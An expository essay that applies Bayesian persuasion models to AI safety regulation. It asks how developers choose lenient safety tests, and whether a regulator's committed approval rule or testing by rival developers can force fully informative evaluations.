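# Whether a committed approval rule can make competing AI developers run informative safety tests

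## How developers' own safety tests can steer a regulator

Before a company releases an advanced AI model, it usually tests the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour and publishes the results in a report called a system card. Governments, customers and the public judge the model largely on those results. Outsiders also run tests, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Anthropic and OpenAI also word their commitments to outside testing loosely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote Anthropic's safety policy, which provides for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which does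 so "when available and feasible".

Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must now bring in qualified outside evaluators, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents and run its own evaluations. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still decide much of what counts as evidence. Her example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI tested what the model could do, the model sometimes refused the dangerous task it was set. OpenAI scored each refusal as a success, on the view that the model was able but unwilling. This was the cautious choice, but it was OpenAI's to make, and counting refusals as failures would have made the same model look less capable.

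Economists study such situations as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides what evidence to produce and a receiver acts on it. Here the sender is a developer and the receiver is a regulator that can refuse a model's release. The regulator would like better evidence than developers have reason to give. One proposal is for the regulator to commit in advance to how it will act on whatever the evidence leads it to believe. This commitment may have more force when several developers compete. Both ideas are easier to assess after considering one developer and a regulator that promises nothing.

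### Tests and beliefs

Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe, and neither the developer nor the regulator knows which. Both start with the same prior probability that it is safe, which is 0.4 in the example used from here on. A test is any procedure whose results depend, perhaps noisily, on whether the model is safe. If the only results are "pass" and "fail", the share of safe models that would pass and the share of unsafe models that would pass fully describe the test. The developer chooses both numbers, in practice by deciding how many attacks to try, which tasks to include, where to put the pass mark and when to stop.

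Once the result is in, the regulator revises its probability by Bayes' rule. The revised figure is the posterior. After a pass it is

P(safe given pass) = P(pass given safe) × P(safe) / P(pass),

where P(pass) counts the passes of safe and unsafe models together. If every safe model passes and a third of unsafe ones do, P(pass) is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6, and the posterior after a pass is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. After a fail it is 0, because only unsafe models fail.

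The developer cannot choose these posteriors freely, because their average, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal the prior. Here, 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4. So no test can raise the regulator's confidence on average. A test that sometimes raises it must at other times lower it, and the more a good result raises confidence, the rarer that result must be or the more a bad result must lower confidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the paper that founded this literature, call a set of posteriors that meets this condition "Bayes plausible". They also prove that this is the only condition, so some test can produce any set of posteriors, with any probabilities, that averages to the prior. To produce a posterior *q* with probability *w*, the corresponding result must occur with probability *wq*/0.4 when the model is safe and *w*(1 − *q*)/0.6 when it is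 unsafe. The developer can therefore search over sets of posteriors that average to 0.4 instead of over every conceivable test.

### One developer that always wants approval

The regulator's payoff is 1 for approving a safe model, −4 for approving an unsafe one, and 0 for refusing. If *p* is its posterior probability that the model is safe, its expected payoff from approval is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, which is zero at *p* = 0.8. A case-by-case regulator, which makes no promise and takes whichever decision looks best after seeing the evidence, therefore approves when *p* is at least 0.8 and refuses otherwise. The developer's payoff is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, whether or not its model is safe.

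Without a test, the posterior probability that the model is safe stays at 0.4, and the regulator refuses approval. With a perfect test, the regulator approves exactly the safe models, so the developer gets approval with probability 0.4. The developer can raise that probability by making the test slightly lenient. The table shows the results when every safe model passes and the developer varies the share of unsafe models that also pass.

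| Unsafe models that pass | Posterior after a pass | Probability of approval | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One in twelve | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| One in six | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One in three | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The developer's best test is as lenient as it can be while a pass still convinces the regulator. It passes every safe model and one in six unsafe models, which gives a 0.5 probability of approval. No other test can do better, even with more grades or other kinds of results. The regulator approves only when its posterior probability that the model is safe is at least 0.8, and this posterior averages 0.4 across all test results, so the probability of approval cannot exceed 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

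Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same answer with a graphical method that also works in harder cases. The graph plots the developer's payoff against the posterior. The payoff is 0 until the posterior reaches 0.8, where it jumps to 1. The lowest concave curve that lies on or above this plot rises in a straight line from a payoff of 0 at posterior 0 to a payoff of 1 at posterior 0.8. The curve's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the developer can get from any test, which is 0.5 at the prior of 0.4. The best test produces the posteriors at the line's two endpoints, 0 and 0.8.

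"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate but must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts at 0.5 or above. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that 70 per cent are innocent. The judge is certain that the acquitted defendants are innocent, but is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting the others. Likewise, the regulator is certain that a model that fails the developer's test is unsafe, but is exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting one that passes. The developer gains nothing from a test that would make the regulator more confident in the models it approves.

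Because of that indifference, the regulator gains nothing from the test. If a hundred models take the developer's test and fifty pass, forty of them safe and ten unsafe, the regulator gains 40 from approving the safe models and loses 40 from approving the unsafe ones. It ends with 0, the same as if it had refused all hundred without reading the results. Full revelation, meaning tests that leave it certain whether each model is safe, would have brought it 40, or 0.4 per model. A regulator that misjudges the test does worse. If it believes the test passes one in six unsafe models when the true figure is one in four, it approves fifteen unsafe models along with the forty safe ones and loses 20, whereas it would have lost nothing by refusing every model.

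A developer can steer a regulator without lying. The developer announces its test, runs it properly and publishes the result, and the regulator draws the correct inference, knowing why the developer chose that test. The evidence changes the regulator's decisions, since without it the regulator would approve no models. But the developer has designed the test so that only the developer benefits from those changes, leaving the regulator no better off than it would be without the test. Checks against fabricated or hidden results are valuable, but they do not solve this problem.

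One of two details of the solution that may look suspicious is that the regulator approves at a posterior of exactly 0.8, where it is indifferent between approving and refusing. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that, with finitely many states and decisions, the sender's payoff does not depend on how the receiver breaks ties, so long as each decision the receiver might take is the only best one at some belief. The example meets this condition because approval is the only best decision at a posterior of 1 and refusal is the only best decision at 0. The developer could pass one unsafe model in seven, which raises the posterior to about 0.82, where the regulator strictly prefers to approve, and leaves the probability of approval at 0.49. In the paper's counterexample, a judge thinks two sentences equally just but the prosecutor finds one of them abhorrent,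 so the prosecutor's payoff depends on how the judge breaks ties.

The regulator can lose as much with a high prior as with a low one. At a prior of 0.9, it would approve without any evidence, for an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so a developer that always wants approval has no reason to run an informative test. Full revelation would have been worth 0.9, so the regulator again loses 0.4, this time because it trusts developers enough not to require evidence.

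### What makes one test better than another

The developer's best test is less informative than a perfect one in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell. Test A is more informative than test B if someone who had only A's results could produce B's by adding noise to them. The developer's best test is equivalent to running a perfect test and, each time it finds an unsafe model, rolling a die and reporting a pass on a six. A more informative test never leaves a regulator worse off, whatever the stakes, provided the regulator takes the best decision at each posterior, since the regulator could always add the noise itself.

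Blackwell's order does not rank every pair of tests. It cannot rank the developer's test against a strict one that passes half the safe models and no unsafe ones, because neither is a noisy version of the other. The regulator in the example prefers the strict test, which is worth 0.2 to it. A regulator that lost only 0.25 by approving an unsafe model would approve at any posterior above 0.2. The strict test is worthless to that regulator, because even a model that fails is safe with probability 0.25 and would still be approved. It would prefer the developer's lenient test, which identifies fifty models in a hundred as certainly unsafe. So it is often a mistake to ask whether one testing regime is more informative than another without saying whose decision it serves. Full revelation is the exception because it ranks above every other test, which makes it the natural benchmark.

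### Why honest reporting does not help

Two older theories of strategic communication give different answers to this problem. In the first, cheap talk, the sender already knows the truth and can say anything without penalty. Kamenica and Gentzkow take Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model as the standard case. If developers knew whether their models were safe and could simply tell the regulator, they would all say whatever won approval. Their claims would then carry no information, so the posterior would stay at 0.4 and the regulator would refuse everyone.

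In the second theory, disclosure, the sender also knows the truth but cannot lie; it can only be vague or stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked this case out separately in 1981. A developer with a safe model proves it, because proof wins approval. The regulator infers that a developer offering no proof has none, and refuses approval. The regulator therefore learns the truth and gets its 0.4 without promising anything. *Ex-Ante Design of Persuasion Games* (Gao and Luo, 2023) compares disclosure with persuasion in the sale of a used car. If the seller knows the car's quality and cannot lie about it, the buyer does as well as if she knew it herself. But a buyer who would not have bought without evidence gains nothing when the seller does not know the quality and orders an inspection whose precision he controls.

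Both sellers are honest, but they learn the truth at different times. Disclosure works because the owner of a good car already knows it is good and wants to set it apart from bad ones. A developer that picks its test before it knows how its model will do can't yet set itself apart, so it picks the test that serves it best on average across safe and unsafe models. Real developers fall somewhere in between. A company that has worked on a model for a year presumably knows more about it than the regulator does, which brings it closer to the disclosure case. But the regulator can conclude from silence that a model is unsafe only if it is sure the developer could have proved a safe model safe. If the developer can plausibly answer that nobody has conclusive evidence yet, its silence is much weaker evidence that the model is unsafe.

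The persuasion model assumes a good deal of honesty. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, divide this into three assumptions, which are that the receiver sees which test the sender chose, the sender discloses everything it learned, and the sender cannot falsify a result. Drug trials come fairly close to meeting them, since companies must submit a trial's design to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance and a departure from the design invalidates the study. AI testing is further from meeting them. Brundage and colleagues note that readers can rarely tell from published material the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. This leaves room for selective disclosure, where a developer runs several tests and reports only some. It is still best to assume honesty for now, because the regulator gains nothing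 even when developers are honest.

### Who moves first

The case-by-case regulator moves last. The developer picks a test, the result comes in, and the regulator does what is best for it at that posterior. The developer can foresee all this, and it aims at 0.8 because it knows the regulator will accept 0.8. A regulator that commits itself moves first as well as last. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, set out the order of events:

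1. The regulator publishes a binding rule that fixes its decision at every posterior.
2. The developers, knowing the rule, choose their tests.
3. Chance settles which models are safe.
4. The tests produce their results.
5. The regulator works out the posterior and takes the decision the rule prescribes, even if it would now prefer another.

The rule in step 1 is a committed rule, and its bar is the lowest posterior at which it approves a model. The case-by-case regulator behaves as if it had a bar of 0.8, which follows from its payoffs. A committed regulator may set a different bar or let a lottery decide at some posteriors. It may even use a punitive rule, which gives a developer its worst outcome whenever its evidence is less than the rule demands. The commitment must be binding, because the regulator will sometimes regret it. For example, approval at a posterior of 0.9 is worth 0.5 to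 the regulator, but it must forgo that if its rule demands refusal there.

Gao and Luo add the restriction that the decision may depend on the posterior but not on the test that led to it. They defend this on grounds of fairness, arguing that a government with the same belief about two applicants should treat them alike. Under this restriction, the regulator cannot order a particular test and refuse everyone who runs another. It can influence the choice of test only through how it will act on the resulting belief.

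### What "several developers" can mean

The literature on persuasion by several senders covers two different situations. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), every sender produces evidence about the same question and the receiver sees all of it, so a sender can add to what the others reveal but not remove any of it. In AI, this fits several parties testing one model. For example, a developer, a rival and a government institute could all test the same release. OpenAI and Anthropic have done something similar by assessing each other's systems.

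In the other situation, which is closer to ordinary licensing, each developer brings evidence about its own model. Gao and Luo assume the models' qualities are independent. Teja and colleagues allow them to be correlated, as they might be if two companies relied on the same safety technique. Results about the shared question need not hold here, because one developer's test of its own model provides little or no evidence about whether a rival's model is safe, and so cannot expose a lenient test of that model.

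In this second situation, adding developers may achieve nothing. Suppose ten developers have independent models and a case-by-case regulator can approve as many as it likes. Each developer then faces the same problem as the lone developer. Each one's test passes one unsafe model in six, each wins approval with probability 0.5, and the regulator's total payoff is still zero. Competition changes how developers test only if one developer's result affects another's chance of approval, which can happen when their models are correlated or when approvals are scarce. In Teja and colleagues' model, the receiver picks at most one sender, which may be called single-slot approval. A posterior of 0.8 then no longer guarantees approval, because a rival may have 0.9. Teja and colleagues show that without a commitment from the receiver, this pressure sometimes fails to produce full revelation.

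A regulator publishes a rule that assigns a decision, or a lottery over decisions, to every posterior. One or more developers then choose their tests. In equilibrium, no developer could do better by changing its own test while the rule and the other tests stay the same. The first question is whether some rule makes full revelation an equilibrium or, failing that, has an equilibrium with more informative tests than a case-by-case regulator would get. The second is whether that equilibrium is the only one, or whether the developers could settle on a less informative one under the same rule. The third is whether the answers change when there are two developers instead of one. In the running example, the regulator stands to gain up to 0.4 per model.

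## The case that commitment alone is enough

A regulator that can bind itself can get the full 0.4 from a single developer by publishing a rule that it will approve a model only at a posterior of exactly 1. The developer's lenient test then fails to win approval, because a pass leaves the posterior at only 0.8.

A result proves a model safe only if no unsafe model could have produced it. Under this rule, only safe models can win approval, so the developer's chance of approval cannot exceed 0.4. It reaches 0.4 only if every safe model produces such a result. Every other result must then come from an unsafe model, so the regulator always knows whether a model is safe. The developer's only best reply is therefore a test that fully reveals whether a model is safe. The developer's chance of approval falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the regulator's payoff rises from 0 to 0.4 per model.

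A lower bar would bring in only part of the gain. If the bar is *b*, somewhere between 0.8 and 1, the developer aims for a posterior of exactly *b* and wins approval with probability 0.4/*b*. Each approval is worth 5*b* − 4 to the regulator, so its expected payoff is

(0.4/*b*) × (5*b* − 4) = 2 − 1.6/*b*.

This is 0 at a bar of 0.8, about 0.22 at 0.9, about 0.32 at 0.95 and 0.4 at 1. Raising the bar makes approvals rarer, but the improvement in the approved models more than compensates. Refusing only at a posterior of 0.8 would achieve almost nothing, since the developer would move to 0.81. The promise to refuse therefore has to cover every posterior below 1.

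### Why the prior does not matter

The argument uses the prior of 0.4 only to calculate payoffs. With any other prior, the developer's chance of approval under the certainty-only rule is at most that prior, and only full revelation achieves that maximum.

| Prior | Chance of approval, case by case | Chance of approval, certainty-only | Regulator's payoff, case by case | Regulator's payoff, certainty-only |
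|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gain is largest when the prior probability that a model is safe is 0.8, where a case-by-case regulator would approve everything and break even. The regulator doesn't need to know this prior to write the rule. Two officials who disagree about how likely a model was to be safe will still agree on whether a test result rules out an unsafe one.

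If the developer responds as predicted, the regulator never has to make a decision it regrets. Its posterior probability that the model is safe is always 1 or 0, so it approves or refuses just as it would have without the commitment. It would regret keeping its promise if it had to refuse a model that was 99 per cent likely to be safe, but the developer has no reason to create that situation.

Competition cannot increase disclosure here, because a single developer already chooses full revelation. With ten developers and a separate decision on each, full revelation is each developer's only best reply, whatever its rivals do, so there is no equilibrium in which they reveal less.

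### A model with many developers

The example has two types of AI model, two decisions and a developer with very simple preferences. Gao and Luo's general model shows how much of the argument holds without those simplifications. The version of their paper that covers many senders in its main text is *Ex-Ante Design of Persuasion Games*, from March 2024. By January 2025 the paper was titled *Prior-Free Predictions for Persuasion*, and its main question had become which outcomes a receiver can secure whatever the prior. The January 2026 version, *Robust Information Acquisition Design*, keeps that emphasis and covers one sender in the main text and many in an appendix.

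Each sender has a type, which for a developer could be "safe" or "unsafe", or one of several grades of risk. The types are random and independent, and nobody knows them at the start. The receiver chooses one of finitely many outcomes, each of which settles every sender's case, such as "approve developers 1 and 3, refuse developer 2". A sender's payoff *u*(*r*, *t*) depends on the outcome *r* and its own type *t*, but not on its rivals' types. The receiver commits to a rule that assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to every list of posteriors, with one posterior per sender. Each sender can choose any test of its own type.

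Gao and Luo ask which allocations the receiver can bring about in this way. An allocation, written *p*, specifies the outcome, or lottery over outcomes, for each combination of true types. The regulator's ideal allocation is to approve safe models and refuse unsafe ones. When a lone developer faces a case-by-case regulator, the resulting allocation is to approve every safe model and to approve an unsafe one with probability one-sixth.

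### Why truthful tests are enough

A test is truthful if it fully reveals the developer's type. Gao and Luo first show that if a receiver can achieve an allocation with some rule and some set of tests, it can also achieve that allocation with truthful tests and a suitably changed rule. This result is related to the revelation principle in mechanism design, which lets a designer consider only schemes where participants report honestly.

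The regulator can replace randomness in the test with randomness in the approval rule. Suppose a lenient test passes one unsafe model in six. The regulator could instead require a test that reveals whether each model is safe, then roll a die for each unsafe model and approve it on a six. Safe and unsafe models would be approved at the same rates as before. No regulator would want this allocation of approvals, but the same construction works for any allocation, including better ones.

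The developer must also want to test truthfully under the new rule, and the March 2024 proof has a gap here. It changes the rule only at certainty and keeps the old decisions everywhere else. In the example, truthful testing would then give the developer a 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5 chance of approval. But if the developer kept its old lenient test, half its models would reach a posterior of 0.8 and be approved outright, while the other half would be certainly unsafe and still have a 1/6 chance of approval. The developer's overall chance would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/6, or about 0.58, so it would not test truthfully.

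The regulator can close the gap in the example by refusing approval whenever its posterior is strictly between 0 and 1. If a test result leaves the regulator unsure, the developer then loses the chance of approval that models with that result would have had if the test had revealed the truth.

In the January 2026 version, Gao and Luo give a general proof, but it lets the receiver's rule depend on the test as well as on the posterior. If the developer runs the truthful test, the receiver carries out *p*. If the developer runs any other test, the receiver chooses the developer's worst outcome at the resulting posterior. That test then gives the developer a payoff no higher than it did under the old rule, where its payoff was already no higher than the equilibrium test's. The equilibrium test's payoff was exactly that of *p*, which truthful testing gives under the new rule, so the developer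 can't gain by running a different test.

They add that the result can fail if the receiver must use rules that depend only on posteriors, since some allocations may then be possible only with noisy tests. This limitation doesn't weaken the case for commitment, because a regulator that wants full revelation wants truthful tests anyway.

### The worst outcome at an uncertain posterior

The next step is to find the rule that best supports truthful testing. Suppose truthful tests are already an equilibrium under some rule that depends only on posteriors. A modified rule keeps the same outcomes except where exactly one developer's type remains uncertain. There, it gives that developer the outcome with the lowest expected payoff for it at that posterior. Gao and Luo call this punitive rule a grim trigger.

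The change doesn't affect the payoff from truthful testing, because truthful developers never produce an uncertain posterior. It can only lower the payoff from departing. A developer that had no reason to depart under the old rule still has none, so if any such rule makes truthful testing an equilibrium with a given allocation, the punitive rule does too. This argument doesn't depend on what happens when two developers leave the regulator uncertain at the same time, because an equilibrium only has to survive changes by one developer at a time.

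When the receiver is still unsure of the sender's type, the outcome that is worst on average may not be the worst for any one type. Suppose one type gets 0, 1 and 10 from outcomes A, B and C, and another gets 10, 1 and 0. If the two types are equally likely, A and C are each worth 5 on average, so the harshest choice is B, which is worth 1. If the receiver knew the type, it could impose an outcome worth 0. Mixing types together can therefore protect a sender, because the receiver can't tell which outcome would be worst for it.

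### The constraint at every belief

Whether the threat is strong enough comes down to one inequality. Let *u*(*p*; *t*) be what a developer of type *t* expects from the allocation when every developer tests truthfully, averaging over its rivals' possible types. Truthful testing is an equilibrium under the punitive rule if and only if, for every developer and every belief μ about its type,

Σ μ(*t*) *u*(*p*; *t*) ≥ min over *r* of Σ μ(*t*) *u*(*r*, *t*).

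The left side is what the developer would get on average if the regulator learned the truth about a group of models in which the types have proportions μ. The right side is what the developer would get if it left the regulator unsure about the whole group and suffered the worst outcome. The inequality must hold at each belief separately, so Gao and Luo call it pointwise.

The condition is necessary because, if it fails at some belief, the developer can do better than testing truthfully. As long as the prior gives every type a positive probability, the developer can design a test that leaves the regulator with that belief a small fraction of the time and reveals the truth otherwise. The developer does better than it would with a truthful test in the first case and equally well in the second, so truthful testing was not its best reply.

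Conversely, suppose the inequality holds everywhere. Then at each uncertain posterior a test might produce, the developer gets no more than it would get on average if the true type were revealed. The posteriors average back to the prior, so no test gives the developer more than truthful testing does.

In the running example, the left side at a posterior *q* is *q*, the probability that the model is safe and wins approval. The right side is 0, since the regulator can refuse. So the inequality holds at every belief. It would also hold for any other allocation, because no allocation can give a developer less than its worst outcome. This works because the example satisfies the worst-outcome condition, under which refusal is the developer's least preferred decision whether or not its model is safe.

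The inequality does not include the developer's own prior, which is why the certainty-only rule worked in every row of the table. The later versions build on this fact. In the January 2026 version, Gao and Luo prove that a receiver can secure an allocation at every prior if and only if a punitive rule that depends only on posteriors can secure it with truthful tests.

### Gentler punishments

The regulator does not always need the harshest threat available. In one of Gao and Luo's applications, a school district must announce how it will match students to schools before the students decide which exams to take. Schools care about ability, and how much they can learn about it depends on which exams a student chooses. The district can use deferred acceptance, in which students apply to schools in order of preference and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best.

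Schools can make a student choose informative exams simply by ranking her last whenever her results leave her ability in doubt. The place she gets when ranked last does not depend on her ability, and deferred acceptance with known abilities never gives her a place she likes less. Truthful testing is therefore at least as good for her at every belief, which satisfies the inequality. Gao and Luo prove a similar result for awarding a single prize, a case close to single-slot approval. If no applicant gains when a rival wins, it is enough to exclude an applicant who deviates and choose the best of the others.

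### Why a finite list of beliefs will do

The inequality has to hold at infinitely many beliefs, but checking it at finitely many is enough. For each outcome, the beliefs that make it the worst one form a region with flat sides, and these regions together cover all possible beliefs. Within a region the punishment stays the same, so both sides of the inequality change linearly with the belief. The difference between them is therefore lowest at one of the region's finitely many corners, and if the inequality holds at the corners, it holds throughout the region.

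No allocation can fail at a corner where the type is certain, because it cannot give a known type less than that type's worst outcome. Only the corners where two or more outcomes tie for worst need checking. These corners depend only on the developer's payoffs, so the same list works for every allocation and every prior.

An example from the March 2024 version has a single sender with three types and three outcomes. The table gives the sender's payoffs.

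| Type | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 100 |

Suppose the receiver wants B for type 1, C for type 2 and A for type 3. Truthful testing gives the sender a payoff of 0 whatever its type. Mixing any two types doesn't help the sender, because some outcome always has a negative expected payoff. If types 1 and 2 are equally likely, for instance, the receiver picks C and the sender's expected payoff is −0.5. But if all three types are equally likely, every outcome gives the sender an expected payoff of 33, so the receiver can't punish it. The inequality would require 0 to be at least 33, so this allocation can't be achieved.

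Only four beliefs need checking here. Three of them assign probability 101/102 to one type and 1/102 to another, and the allocation passes at all three. It fails at the fourth, which is the even mix. Someone who checked only mixtures of two types would wrongly conclude that the receiver could get what it wanted.

### Letting the rule depend on the test

A regulator could also base its treatment of a developer on which test it ran. This strengthens the threat, because the regulator can punish a developer for choosing any test other than the truthful one, even when the result happens to leave no doubt. Gao and Luo show that the inequality then needs to hold only at the prior belief.

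If the receiver has committed to punishing deviations, a developer's best deviation is to reveal nothing, because the receiver could use any further information only to punish more effectively. This follows from Blackwell's result that better information never hurts a decision-maker, applied to a receiver trying to make the developer as badly off as possible.

The three-type example shows why it matters whether the rule can depend on the test as well as the posterior. Suppose type 1 has a prior probability of 0.99 and the other two have 0.005 each. If the rule depends only on posteriors, the sender can run a test that leaves the receiver with an even mix of the three types 1.5 per cent of the time and otherwise proves the type is 1. The sender gets 33 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of about 0.5, compared with 0 from truthful testing. If the rule can depend on the test,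 the receiver imposes outcome C whenever it sees this test. The sender still gets 33 when the mix is even, but it now gets −1 instead of 0 in the other 98.5 per cent of cases. Its average falls to about −0.5, so it prefers truthful testing.

Gao and Luo nevertheless restrict the rule to posteriors. Fairness between applicants is one reason to do so. Another is that the stronger rule would sometimes oblige a regulator to refuse a model it knew to be safe, because the developer had proved its safety with the wrong test. The stronger rule also loses independence from the prior, because what it can achieve depends on whether the inequality holds at that prior. Colleges that accept either of two admissions exams and say they care only about the score are in effect following a restricted rule.

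In the running example, the regulator gains nothing by letting its approval rule depend on the test as well as the posterior, because refusal is already the worst outcome it can threaten at every posterior. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) lets the rule depend on both, but Gao and Luo point out that this doesn't help the receiver there either, because the single sender ranks the outcomes the same way whatever the truth is.

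### What the result assumes

The case for relying on commitment alone rests on these assumptions:

1. The regulator can bind itself to refuse a model even when approving it has become the better decision, and developers believe that it will.
2. Developers know the rule before they choose their tests, and at that point they know no more than the regulator about whether their own models are safe.
3. Every conceivable test is available, including one that settles the question completely.
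4. Tests cost developers nothing. Gao and Luo say that their results extend easily to arbitrarily small costs of a standard kind, but that they do not know how to handle fixed costs that do not shrink.
5. The regulator sees which test each developer ran and the whole of its result, and it draws the correct inference.
6. The safety of one developer's model is independent of the safety of another's, and each developer's payoff depends only on the decision and on its own model.
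7. The regulator has a punishment harsh enough to satisfy the inequality at every belief. The worst-outcome condition guarantees this for any allocation the regulator might want.
8. Developers settle on the truthful equilibrium. In the running example they have no other, but the general result shows only that truthful testing is an equilibrium, and it allows a developer to be indifferent between truthful testing and something less informative.

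## The case that competition is enough

The certainty-only rule works only if the regulator can commit to refusing a model that it would by then prefer to approve. An older idea, which requires no such commitment, is that when parties with opposing interests produce the evidence, each will expose what the other would rather leave vague. Courts rely on this when a prosecutor faces a defence lawyer. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, note that the same belief has helped to justify a free press and limits on media ownership. That paper examines when the belief is true, and their companion paper on rich signal spaces contains the strongest case for it.

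### A rival can add evidence but not take it away

When several parties test the same model and the regulator sees every result, each party can add evidence but cannot remove any. In the rich-signals paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica also let each party run any test, including one whose results depend on the results of the others' tests. A party can then turn the others' evidence into any more informative body of evidence.

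So an outcome cannot last if even one party would prefer a more informative one, since that party would simply run the extra test.

The concave envelope, which gave a lone developer's best payoff at the prior, also determines which outcomes can be equilibria. At any posterior the regulator reaches, the height of a party's envelope is the highest expected payoff that party could get by testing further. If its payoff is already that high, it will stop testing. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, with two or more parties, a set of posteriors that averages to the prior is an equilibrium outcome if and only if every party's payoff meets its envelope at every posterior in the set. One can therefore find the equilibria by listing the beliefs at which each party would stop testing and keeping the beliefs that appear on every list. The result assumes that no party picks its test at random.

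### A rival that gains from refusal

The running example now includes a rival that can test the developer's model and gains if the regulator refuses it. The regulator still decides case by case, approving the model at a posterior of 0.8 or more.

| Party | Beliefs at which it would stop testing |
|---|---|
| Developer | 0, and everything from 0.8 to 1 |
| Rival | Everything below 0.8, and 1 |
| Both | 0 and 1 |

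When the regulator's belief that a model is safe is between 0 and 0.8, it refuses approval, so the developer has nothing to lose from a further test and might win approval. From 0.8 up to certainty, the regulator approves, so the rival has nothing to lose from a further test and might block approval. Neither company can gain from further testing only when the regulator is certain that the model is safe or certain that it is unsafe, so every equilibrium is fully revealing. Without committing to any rule, the regulator gets 0.4 per model, the same as under the certainty-only rule.

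The rival's best response to a lenient test is to prove that a few of the approved models are safe, which lowers the posterior for the rest. Suppose 50 of 100 models pass the developer's test, 40 of them safe and 10 unsafe, and the regulator approves all 50. The rival then runs a test that proves one in twenty safe models to be safe but can't distinguish the other safe models from the unsafe ones. Two models are proven safe. Only 38 of the remaining 48 are safe, so their posterior falls to 0.79 and the regulator refuses them all. The developer could leave a bigger margin above the approval threshold, but the rival can do something similar at any posterior below 1. At 0.9, for example, it can get about half of the models that passed refused.

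The two sides also cannot settle at exactly 0.8, where the regulator is indifferent. If the regulator approves at 0.8, the rival can push most of the models just below it, as above. If the regulator refuses, the developer can run a slightly stricter test and push nearly all of them just above 0.8.

Gentzkow and Kamenica add a defence lawyer to the earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge. Without the prosecutor, the lawyer would gather no evidence and the judge would acquit everyone. When the lawyer and the prosecutor both investigate, the judge learns the truth in every case.

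It doesn't matter how much the rival gains from a refusal, as long as it gains something, because with only two possible decisions each party wants to make its preferred one as likely as possible. But this assumes that tests are free. A rival may not bother to test if it would gain only a little from a refusal and testing would take months and use a great deal of computing power. The argument also assumes that the rival wants a refusal. An AI company might well welcome a competitor's delay, but it might also worry that a refusal would cast doubt on its own, similar model.

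### What rivals with shared interests keep back

A second tester that also wants approval adds little. It has the same stopping points as the developer, so the lenient test, with posteriors of 0 and 0.8, is still an equilibrium, and the regulator's payoff is again zero. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, but only because neither party can undo what the other reveals. Both prefer the lenient outcome, so Gentzkow and Kamenica treat full revelation as a coordination failure and suggest looking at the least informative equilibria.

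Most real rivals agree on some things and disagree on others. In another of their examples, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue over whether the CIA extracted a terrorist's confession legally or by torture. They want opposite verdicts, but both want to keep terrorists from learning the agency's methods. If they care little about secrecy, the judge learns the truth. If they care a great deal, neither reveals anything. In between, the judge ends up fairly confident one way or the other but may never be certain. At one intermediate level of concern, for example, the judge can end up putting the probability of torture at either 0.25 or 0.75.

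Their example of two companies that advertise is closer to the AI case. Either both products are bad, both are good, or only the second is good, and each company can publish evidence about either product. The companies have opposing interests in whether buyers think the second product is better than the first, so buyers always learn whether it is. But both companies gain if buyers think both products are good, so when the products are equal, buyers may never learn whether they are both good or both bad. If AI developers behaved the same way, a regulator could count on them to expose how one model is more dangerous than another, but not to expose a weakness that all their models share, such as a flaw in a training method that the whole industry uses.

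Rivals with shared interests can also end up answering the wrong question. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two senders have identical aims, and the receiver has two questions, one of which matters to her about a hundred times as much as the other. The senders do best if they answer only the important question. But if one sender answers the minor question, neither can gain by also answering the important one, so the receiver may learn only about the minor question. She would have done better if the senders had colluded. The theorem does not rule this out, because neither outcome is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense.

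Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, found a way to get the truth even from experts who almost certainly want the same thing. A policymaker must decide on a policy that is equally likely to be good or bad. Two experts will know which it is, and each is probably biased in favour of the policy but has a small chance of sharing the policymaker's aims. If she listens to both, they may both recommend the policy regardless, and she does little better than guessing. If she instead looks at how each expert's advice will depend on the facts, picks one expert and hears only that one, she makes the right decision every time. An expert who isn't picked has no influence, so each has a reason to offer slightly better information than the other, until neither holds anything back. The result fails if the experts are certain to want the same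 thing. It also depends on a kind of promise, because the policymaker has to ignore a report she could have read.

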